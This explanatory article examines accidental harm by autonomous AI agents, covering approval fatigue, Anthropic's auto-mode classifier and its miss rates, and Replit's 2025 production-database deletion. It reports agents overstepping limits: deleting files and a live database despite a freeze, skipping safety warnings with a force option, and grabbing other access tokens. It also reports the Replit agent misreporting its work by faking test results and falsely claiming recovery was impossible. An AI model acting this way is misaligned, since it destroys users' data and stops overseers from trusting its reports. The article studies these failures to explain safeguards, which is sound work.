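# AI agents that act on their own, and the damage they do by accident

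## What an AI agent is and how it can do harm nobody intended

An AI agent is a language model placed in a program that lets it take actions towards a goal over many steps. On its own, a language model only produces text, such as an answer to a question someone types. In an agent, some of that text is commands, which the surrounding program carries out. An agent can therefore edit files, run other software, send email, fill in web forms and spend money. Many of the most widely used agents write computer code, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor. Others sort mail, file expense claims or shop online.

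Agents also destroy things that nobody asked them to touch. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run unchecked.) Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe weaknesses or demonstrated attacks. The collection excludes cases in which the user explicitly asked for the destruction.

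### The agent cycle

Every agent runs on a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one used by OpenAI's Codex. The program around the model first assembles a long text containing general instructions, a list of available tools, rules about when to ask for permission, the name of the agent's working folder and, at the end, the user's task. The program sends this text to the model, which returns either a message to the user, which ends the work, or a tool call, which requests a single action such as running a command, deleting a file or sending an email. After a tool call, the program performs the action, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. A single task can take hundreds of rounds.

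The model acts on a computer only through the harness, the ordinary software around it that passes it information, carries out its tool calls and enforces any limits. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also counts the configuration as part of the harness, so two companies can run the same model under very different rules.

The difference between the model and the harness matters when a user wants to forbid an action. Typing "do not delete anything" adds a sentence to the text that the model reads, which makes a deletion less likely but does not block it. Zhong and colleagues found that the model had failed to follow explicit instructions in 56 of the 290 reports. A harness can block deletions whatever text the model produces, but only if it refuses every command that would delete something.

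A model can also take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, called its context window. When the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. Suppose a user says that the folder "Tax" is off limits. Two hundred tool calls later, the harness has condensed the history, and the condensed version may omit that instruction. Zhong and colleagues count 28 reports in which an instruction dropped out of the agent's text.

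The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, in a step called sampling. The same task can therefore lead to different tool calls each time the agent runs, and over enough runs even an unlikely bad call tends to occur.

### One small task: "free up disk space"

Suppose the owner of a nearly full laptop types "free up disk space" and goes off to make coffee.

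1. The harness sends the model the task and the list of tools. The model requests a command that lists the largest folders. The harness runs it and adds the result to the text: 60 gigabytes in "render-cache", 35 in "thesis-old", and a lot of small things. Nothing on the disk has changed.
2. The model requests the deletion of "render-cache", and the harness deletes it. The folder held temporary files that a video program will make again when it needs them. This guess was right.
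3. The model requests the deletion of "thesis-old". The name suggests an outdated copy. In fact the folder holds the only recordings of the owner's interviews. The guess is wrong, but so far it is a line of text, and anybody who read the line could still refuse.
4. The harness runs the command. Here the wrong guess becomes a wrong action. Deleting from the command line usually skips the recycle bin, so the recordings are gone unless a backup exists.
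5. On most systems a successful deletion command prints nothing. The text that goes back to the model therefore holds no sign of trouble, and the model produces its closing message: 95 gigabytes freed.

The model had only the folder's name and size to go on, and the owner alone knew the fact that settled the matter. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents fail, illustrates a misread instruction with nearly the same example, an agent that deletes active files because they match the word "old".

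A deletion can go wrong in other ways. In 76 of the reports the agent pursued the wrong goal, for instance deleting files when the user had asked it to archive them. In 50 it had the right goal but went too far. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In 27 the agent planned correctly but ran a faulty command. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", but on the command line a tilde that isn't quoted or escaped stands for the user's home folder, so the command deleted that folder. In 68% of the reports that record the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

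Real incidents come close to the invented laptop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Recovery attempts largely failed. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who explained that most commonly the model had tried to redefine HOME, the system's label for the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the personal folder by mistake. Most of the affected users had given the agent full access with the protections off.

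A chatbot with the same faulty guess would have written "you could delete thesis-old", and the owner would have ignored it. Syed and colleagues point out that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, while an agent may turn the same error into an action that is difficult to reverse. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the reports with a known outcome ended in permanent loss (23% total loss, 17% partial). Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and only 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute, so the share of permanent losses among all agents' mistakes is probably lower.

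Most of what agents do is harmless. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of actions in a sample of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible. Claude itself classified the actions, and an irreversible action is often what the user wanted, such as an email to a customer. Still, at that rate, 250 tool calls would include two irreversible actions on average.

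### What an agent can reach, and who can stop it

The damage from a wrong command depends on what the agent can access. In 42% of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed for impact, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on.

Online systems often control access with an access token, a secret string that gives whoever holds it certain rights on the system. For example, a token for a company's calendar may let any program that presents it move or cancel meetings. The calendar software checks the token but cannot check whether the user intended the change.

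Security engineers have an old rule called least privilege, which says that a program should get only the access its task requires. An agent that writes a monthly report on cloud costs, for example, needs to read the bills but not change anything. Agents do not reliably follow this rule by themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check caught the mismatch.

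The harm an agent can do also depends on which copy of a system it is working on. A production system is the live one that customers use, such as a shop's website with this morning's orders. Staging is a test copy of that website with made-up orders, where an engineer can delete the whole order table without losing anything that matters. An agent that mistakes production for staging can delete real orders with a command that would have been harmless in the test copy.

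The last of these basic safeguards is the approval prompt, a pause in which the harness asks a person to allow or refuse a tool call. On the laptop, a prompt reading "Delete thesis-old? Allow or refuse." would have appeared between steps 3 and 4. It would have saved the recordings, but only if the owner had read it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the laptop's owner, and Anthropic published the figure while promoting an automated replacement for such prompts. Even so, a refusal rate that low makes it hard to treat a click on "allow" as proof that somebody checked the command.

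### Autonomy is a setting

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the model is capable of. They define five levels by the user's role, which ranges from operator, who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who watches it happen. In practice, autonomy is how much the agent does between the points where a person gets involved.

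The laptop's owner could have set the same model to require approval before every command, only before deletions, or never. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes three options for each action, "always allow", "needs approval" and "block", so a user can let an agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

What a person can still do when something goes wrong depends on the setting. Wang and colleagues, who studied 695 documented incidents, compare a journalist whose chatbot declared its love for him in February 2023 with users whose agents delete data. The journalist could close the window, but a user who learns of a deletion after it has finished can no longer stop it. They argue that the same model can fail differently on the same task under different configurations.

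Users tend to require fewer approvals as they get used to an agent. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among people with about 750 sessions. These users had chosen to do so, because the default at the time was to ask before each action. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for individual and team subscribers. In new sessions an automated check now reviews the tool calls and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, and Claude Code asks the user only in some cases. A user who has never changed the settings may therefore be running a more autonomous agent than a year ago.

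### Accident, attack, misuse and plain failure

An unintended consequence is an effect of an agent's action that the person who set the task did not ask for and would not have accepted. The second condition is needed because people welcome some effects they didn't ask for. The laptop's owner never mentioned "render-cache" either, but would have been glad to have it removed.

An agent can cause unintended harm even when nothing breaks. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, imagine a lawyer who tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant also sends it to people outside the in-house team, so confidential material leaves the firm even though every email is delivered correctly. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues describe a hypothetical user who wants ingredients for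 a Japanese cheesecake and whose agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund.

Three other problems can look like accidental harm. In an attack, an outsider causes harm on purpose, usually through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent will read, such as an order to forward the user's last ten messages to a stranger. In misuse, the user intends the harm, as when somebody has an agent wipe a former employer's server. In a simple failure, the agent doesn't complete the task but does no damage. For example, an agent asked to free disk space might report that it found nothing to delete, which wastes a few minutes of the owner's time.

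Shavit and colleagues make almost the same distinctions, using the words "failure", "vulnerability" and "abuse", but their "failure" covers both useless and harmful results. The two are worth separating, because an agent that gives up leaves the recordings where they were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Accidents with agents belong under malfunctions.

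Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, two of which are accidents. In what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, the agent works towards the user's goal but takes a step the user would not have approved. For example, it lacks the right access token, so it searches the computer for another one and uses that. In an honest mistake, the agent has the facts wrong, for instance treating a resource that colleagues share as a private test copy. The other two reasons are prompt injection and a model that pursues a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see the latter in practice.

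A vague request makes it harder to tell whether an agent made a mistake or followed its instructions. One user at Anthropic asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Training can also make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or please people at the expense of truth or good judgement. This can make such cases worse, because a sycophantic agent may carry out a doubtful request that a careful assistant would have questioned.

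The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask first, but Gabriel and colleagues point out that while too few questions invite serious mistakes, too many take away the convenience people wanted. If the agent on the laptop had asked about every folder, the owner could have cleared the disk faster by hand.

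## Why companies sell agents that act without asking

Businesses pay more for finished work than for answers, and an agent that waits for permission at each step finishes less of it. The companies that make agents also face enormous costs and rivals ready to take their customers. Much of the evidence for this became public on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must publish before selling shares on an American stock exchange.

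### The money in finished work

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at about $2.5 billion in February and more than $14 billion by June. Most of Anthropic's income still comes from selling other companies access to its models, but many of those companies use the models to run their own agents.

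Customers who pay by usage, and are billed for how much text the model processes, supplied 80% of the first-half revenue. An agent's task uses far more text than a chatbot's answer, because the harness resends the growing history in every round. A seller paid this way therefore earns more from an agent that works through the night than from one that stops to ask whether it can edit a file. Anthropic gives other reasons for cutting back its permission prompts. The incentive is also weaker with subscribers, who pay a fixed price up to a usage limit, yet they were the first to get unattended work as the default.

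The most important buyers are large firms. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 30, and about 250 of them brought at least $10 million. A firm can compare an agent's bill with the cost of having staff do the same work, which is harder to do with a chatbot's answers. Anthropic advertises its prices in those terms too. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes its statement that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Demand looks much thinner outside programming, since enterprise users who don't write code bring in less than $75 a month on average.

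Anthropic needs the growth to continue because it has promised to pay for computers years ahead. Franzen describes one equipment lease that will cost about $125.2 billion over five years. Some contracts require payment even for capacity Anthropic never uses, while many of its customers have made no long-term commitment. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, counts at least $269 billion owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts all the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, and at that rate even the lower figure equals four years of revenue.

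Investors have put $141 billion into Anthropic, by Mowshowitz's count. Anthropic offers them the prospect of millions of copies of Claude working at the same time, on assignments that last for weeks. In the same document, it warns that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with such systems, and that nobody yet knows when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation that uses it.

Competition also pushes companies to sell agents that act without asking. OpenAI's Codex had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026, 5 million in early June and 20 million in late August. (The last number is close to OpenAI's internal figure for its coding and office agents combined.) In the four weeks to August 10, Codex grew by 20.8% and Claude Code by 5.2%, according to estimates that Huxiu cites. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that in July, Anthropic raised Claude Code's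 weekly usage limits by 50% within hours of OpenAI's announcement that it had passed 7 million users. The surge in Codex users followed the release of GPT-5.6, the model whose file deletions OpenAI investigated in July.

A weekly user count includes anyone who opened the product once, so it doesn't reliably show how much work agents do unsupervised. OpenAI also reports that 98% of its own employees use Codex agents, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that every figure in OpenAI's study comes from the company itself. Revenue is better evidence of demand because customers had to pay for the product.

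### From one browser to the whole computer

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025 to subscribers in the United States, needed little access. It clicked and typed in a web browser that ran on OpenAI's servers, so it could not open or change the files on the user's computer. Users typed their passwords and card details themselves, and Operator asked for confirmation before steps such as placing an order.

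Coding agents moved onto the user's machine. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with a version of Codex in April. Both run in the terminal, the window where programmers type commands. Unless the harness restricts it, an agent running there can access whatever the programmer can, including personal files and any access tokens saved on the computer. Claude Code originally limited this access by asking the user before running any command or changing any file.

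Desktop agents then brought similar access to people who don't program. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released in January 2026, reads files, operates applications and carries out long tasks without showing the underlying code. OpenAI gave Codex a desktop app in February and the ability to operate other programs in April, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026). By June about a fifth of Codex's users were knowledge workers, people who do office work such as reports, spreadsheets and contracts. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) adds that their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers, and that users increasingly run several tasks in parallel. Users who work this way can't watch every task as it runs.

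In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat app. Until then, people at least had to open a separate product to hand over control. Now a user can start with a simple question and end up with an agent working through files in the same conversation.

OpenClaw, a free assistant that the programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under another name, can ask for more access than any of these. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Owners connect it to their email, calendar and files, and can let it run commands and start work on a schedule when nobody is present. One OpenClaw agent deleted emails from its owner's inbox after being told to wait for approval. So many people gave it this much access because they wanted an assistant that could get at everything. Sales targets can't explain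 their choice, because the software is open source.

### How much freedom users give

Anthropic looked at how people use that freedom in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which covered millions of interactions. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval more often than newer users did, but they also interrupted it more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

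Most of these stretches are short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. They then became somewhat shorter, possibly because the number of users doubled and the newcomers brought smaller jobs. Overnight runs were rare in early 2026, but companies had good reason to make them more common.

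Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". The Decoder, a German news site about AI, noted that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make much the same argument. All three companies sell the products they think people should use more. Anthropic cited an estimate by the evaluator METR that its model Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But a model may do the same tasks in minutes, so a 45-minute turn doesn't prove that users are holding it back.

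Anthropic's internal figures are stronger evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But those employees know the tool unusually well, and Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded.

People are less involved when agents do harder work. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Both percentages are probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes counted a human as involved when there was none. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

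### Approval fatigue

People who answer approval prompts all day stop reading them. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. When it introduced an automated alternative, it reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. For comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. The comparison is only suggestive, because users may reject a sensible plan when they prefer another one.

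The experiment with paid testers supports the idea more directly. The testers refused about 17% of the clearly dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so practice at spotting them cannot have affected the results. The decline fits the explanation that people gradually stop looking.

Many users had already found ways around the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Nearly half of terminal users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program also allows one that deletes the user's files.

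Anthropic's answer was auto mode, which it launched in March 2026. The announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), says that with the old default "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, takes over most of the approving.

1. The harness lets some actions through without any check, including reading and searching files and editing files inside the project folder.
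2. Other actions, such as running most commands or fetching a web page, go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier examines the action again, this time reasoning step by step. This second look clears most of the false alarms.
4. If the action stays blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

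The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed those because an agent could give a persuasive but false justification, such as that the user had implicitly agreed earlier. OpenAI has a similar mode in Codex called Auto-review.

In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers had. Real mistakes are harder to catch. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed. For example, one user had written "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to a program's code). The classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, which the user had not mentioned.

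Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. The comparison is imperfect, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two for different work, and because another model graded the harm. The result still makes it hard to argue that approval prompts, as people actually use them, are safer.

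Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. On October 22, 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for subscribers, although it had published results only for Claude Code. An office worker who has never used a terminal may be less able than a programmer to judge a command in a permission prompt, and may also be less likely to have a backup when the classifier makes a mistake.

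### The case for letting agents work alone

Supporters first argue that these agents save time. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes an agent that started at 10 p.m., worked until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning. If it had stopped at 10:05 p.m. to ask for permission, it would have sat idle all night. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users produced about 25% more pull requests. That fits the argument, but teams that adopt a new mode early may already have been speeding up, and a count of pull requests doesn't include the time people later spend fixing bad ones.

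Agents also let people do things they previously couldn't. OpenAI reports that office workers use Codex to build small tools that used to require an engineer. At Adobe, a team responsible for prices and promotions on web pages in more than 90 countries and 30 languages has an agent build and check the pages, and engineers review the finished changes. People who can't program are poorly equipped to judge an agent's commands, so asking them to approve each one mostly delays the work.

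Anthropic uses this to argue that rules requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that the important thing is whether a person can step in when it matters. The tester experiment supports the first claim. The second rests partly on experienced users interrupting more often, which is weaker evidence than it seems. In Anthropic's breakdown, people interrupted to give missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The breakdown doesn't show how often interrupting prevented damage, and a deletion may finish before anybody can interrupt it.

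### The case against selling full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, argue against building the most autonomous agents in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, a program only prints the model's text. At higher levels, the model chooses which tool to use, and then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, fully autonomous level, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance.

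They argue that each increase in an agent's autonomy gives up some human control, and that most of the risks grow as autonomy does. An error that does little harm at the lowest level of autonomy can, at higher levels, lead an agent to choose the wrong tool and then make further errors. Actions that are safe individually may also combine into something harmful, which makes it hard to write limits that cover every case. They examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and accepted that autonomy can benefit several, such as efficiency. But they found no clear benefit in full autonomy, and prefer agents that leave people some control.

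Mitchell and colleagues published in February 2025, the month Claude Code appeared, and worked from product descriptions, surveys and earlier research. A coding agent that runs without permission checks, on a computer with no other restrictions, now comes close to their top level, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions start without those checks. But usage data since then complicate their view that risk rises as people give up approvals. Serious harm was less common in flagged sessions in auto mode than in those with manual approval, presumably because the classifier did more checking than the users had.

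Much therefore depends on whether a second model counts as control. Mitchell and colleagues want humans to keep the ability to say "no", but auto mode leaves most refusals to software. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing independent warning systems. A programmer answering the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon usually has only one line of text to go on, and the experiment suggests that a human in that position adds little. The 1980 example is a good argument for giving people fewer decisions and better information about each. The gains that Anthropic's customers report come from agents that still have some limits, so they are not evidence that removing those limits would help.

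Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, objects to the access that agents need. At the South by Southwest conference in March 2025, Whittaker described an agent that finds a concert, books the tickets, puts the date in the calendar and messages the user's friends. The agent needs access to the browser, a credit card, the calendar and the messaging app, which together come close to full control of the device. Whittaker expected much of that data to go to a company's servers, because the most capable models are too large to run on a phone. Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. An agent with access to the app would read them after decryption, so the encryption would no longer protect them from the company running the model.

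The products have moved in the direction Whittaker described, from Operator's separate browser to assistants with access to mail, files and chat apps. Better approval would not remove the problem, because approval mainly governs what an agent changes or sends, and Whittaker's objection starts with what it can read. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier doesn't check file reads. It does check attempts to send data elsewhere, and in Anthropic's test with 1,000 artificial examples it missed 5.7% of them. But if the model runs on a company's servers, whatever the agent reads has already left the computer before the model produces its next tool call.

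## Replit, July 2025: an agent deletes a live database during a freeze

On July 10, 2025, Jason Lemkin started building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from descriptions in plain English. People call this way of working "vibe coding". Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who sell business software. He doesn't write code, and he wanted to find out whether he could build a commercial product without hiring a programmer. Nearly all the public evidence about the case comes from Lemkin's posts on X, his screenshots of the agent's messages, and Replit's replies.

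The app was meant to be a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On the seventh day, Lemkin wrote on SaaStr that Replit was the most addictive app he had ever used. In three and a half days he had run up $607.70 in charges beyond his $25 monthly plan, and he didn't mind.

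### From fake contacts to an empty database

Lemkin had posted about problems with the agent before the deletion, and Rebholz (2025) put his posts in order in *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue*. By July 13 the agent had added invented people to the database while trying to fix faults, and had overwritten the database without asking. On July 16 it admitted that it had produced test results from made-up values written into the code. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* recounts that on July 17 Lemkin complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and that it had misreported a unit test (a small automatic check that one part of a program works).

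Lemkin responded with what he called a "code and action freeze". A code freeze is a period, often just before a launch, when nobody at a software company may change the program. Lemkin's freeze also covered anything else the agent might do to the live system. The rules were in replit.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. They prohibited any change without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, published by Lemkin's company, SaaStr, reports eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

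On July 18, the ninth day, the agent rewrote and improved some of the app's main pages, according to a ZDNET article that JikGuard reposted as *Bad vibes* (2025). Then it reported that the database "appears empty". The records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies were gone. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run "npm run db:push" without permission.

Push commands usually change a database's structure, meaning its tables and columns, to match the structure described in the program's code. If the code no longer mentions a column of phone numbers, the command can remove the column along with every number in it. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that toolmakers intended such commands for development, not for live databases.

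The agent said it ran the command because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty, but its account doesn't explain why the database looked that way. If it did, either something had already emptied it or a faulty query had made a full database look empty. The account is also weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model writes such a confession afterwards to fit the conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, provided better evidence when he confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, though his statement doesn't establish which command did it.

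### Why the freeze did not hold

The freeze was only text in the model's input, and the model produced a forbidden command anyway. The harness ran the command because it didn't check the agent's tool calls against the rules in replit.md, and the database executed it because the agent had permission to change its tables. The freeze had no effect on those last two steps, and neither did repeating the warning in capitals, which only added more text to the model's input.

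A technical limit takes effect after the model has produced a command. If Lemkin's agent had connected to the live database with read-only credentials, the model could have produced the same command for the same bad reason, but the database would have returned an error instead of running it. A rule is only an instruction if the forbidden action goes ahead when the model requests it.

Lemkin could not have enforced the freeze with a stricter prompt. According to SaaStr's account, a true freeze was impossible to enforce on Replit at the time. Replit also used one database for previewing, testing and running an app, so every experiment the agent made ran on the live records. When people on X asked why he had let the agent touch the production database at all, Lemkin answered that he "didn't give it permission or ever know it had permission".

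An agent can bypass some safeguards that look like firm limits. Many database tools warn before they delete anything, but offer an option to skip the warning. Drizzle's is called "force", and it accepts all data loss in advance. Madden points out that when a warning stops an automated run, the error message often names this option, so an agent trying to finish its task can use it. In one case he cites, a request to change a single field ended with 87 deleted tables, because a settings file pointed to the production database and the tool never checked.

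Madden works for Prisma, which sells database software, and his article promotes a version with no command for wiping a database. He concedes that no tool can stop a program with the database's password from connecting directly and running any command. Any limit on an agent therefore has to cover the password too.

### The false report that nothing could be saved

After the deletion, Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. The agent replied that Replit could not roll the database back and that it had destroyed all the database's versions. Both statements were false. Replit saved checkpoints of each project, and its introductory documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out.

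The deleted records were recovered, although reports differ on how. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes Lemkin recovering them manually, Fast Company credits Replit, and heise online's *Artificial intelligence* mentions a backup that could be imported. heise online also reports that Lemkin called the project a demo app and put his loss at around 100 hours of work, which is about as long as he had spent on the whole app. Replit agreed to compensate him.

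The false report could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. A user who believes the data is gone has no reason to look for a backup, and may start again from nothing or abandon the project. Delay also does harm, because a rollback discards everything done after the checkpoint. If Lemkin had spent a week retyping the contacts before learning that a rollback would work, he would have had to give up the old records or some of the new work, or merge the two by hand.

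Other people also believed the report. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* stated that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost.

Masad explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". That accounts for the missing knowledge, but the agent could still have said it didn't know. Lemkin called the agent's false statements lies, and SaaStr accused it of trying to conceal the deletion. The agent's first message fits that accusation, since it suggested that "something happened" to clear the data and left out the agent's own command. But a model can make false statements without intending to deceive, and they mislead the person relying on it either way.

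The invented contacts and test results had caused a similar problem during the first week. They came before the deletion, so they can't have been an attempt to hide it, but they made the app seem to work better than it did. Lemkin was using the agent's reports to decide what to fix next, and someone who can't read code has few other ways to check whether an app works. He could click through it, and by July 12 he was spending about 80% of his time doing that.

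Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* quotes the agent's apology, in which it wrongly told Lemkin, "You had protection in place specifically to prevent this." Lemkin had written rules, but nothing enforced them. At his request, the agent also rated the seriousness of what it had done at 95 out of 100, but the rating didn't indicate whether he could recover the data.

Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's report about the database. But asking the same agent again might only have produced another confident answer. It would have been better to check Replit's list of checkpoints, which exists regardless of what the model writes about it.

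### What Replit changed

Masad responded publicly on July 20, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and writing that it "should never be possible". Replit had begun giving each app separate development and production databases, and it released the change in beta the next day. Masad also promised staging environments, a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code, and a fix for the agent's missing documentation. He pointed out that Replit already had backups and could restore a whole project with one click.

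Separate test and live databases would have prevented the loss, because the same command would have emptied only the test copy. Replit started with one database because that made changes simple, according to Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. With two, a person or a tool has to apply each structural change in the test copy to the live database as well, and many of Replit's customers have never heard of that step. Still, separating the two is standard practice among professional developers, and Runtime found it hard to see how Replit had failed to anticipate the problem.

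The planning mode would have helped only if Lemkin had switched it on and left it on. Replit later released it as Plan Mode, in which, according to a launch post listed by PulseAugur, the agent discusses and outlines work without changing the code. That is closer to a real freeze than a sentence in replit.md. But on July 18 Lemkin also wanted the agent to rewrite pages, which would have required leaving the planning mode. He needed a way to block changes to the live data while the agent worked on the rest of the app. In its account, SaaStr also doubted that the new mode would enforce a freeze.

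Better documentation for the agent would not have prevented the deletion, though it might have kept the agent from giving Lemkin a false report. Backups don't prevent deletions either, but in this case they made the loss temporary.

Replit's *Development and production*, its current guide to the two databases, states that the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent can view live data only through a read-only copy. This enforced limit would stop a repeat of the July 18 deletion even if the model ignored every instruction.

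Some gaps remain. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies any changes the agent has made to the test database's structure to the live database. If the agent has removed a column from the test database, publishing can delete that column and its data from the live one. Replit flags changes that could delete data, lets the user try them on a copy, and waits for approval, but the user may not know enough about databases to judge the change. Replit also creates the live database only when the user first publishes the app, so the agent can still change any real customer records loaded before then.

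Separating the development and production databases also changed how recovery works. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, rolling back to a checkpoint now restores the code and the development database but doesn't change the production database. A separate tool restores the production database to an earlier point in time. A user who remembers only that "rollback" saved Lemkin's records could try the wrong tool.

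### How much one user's experiment proves

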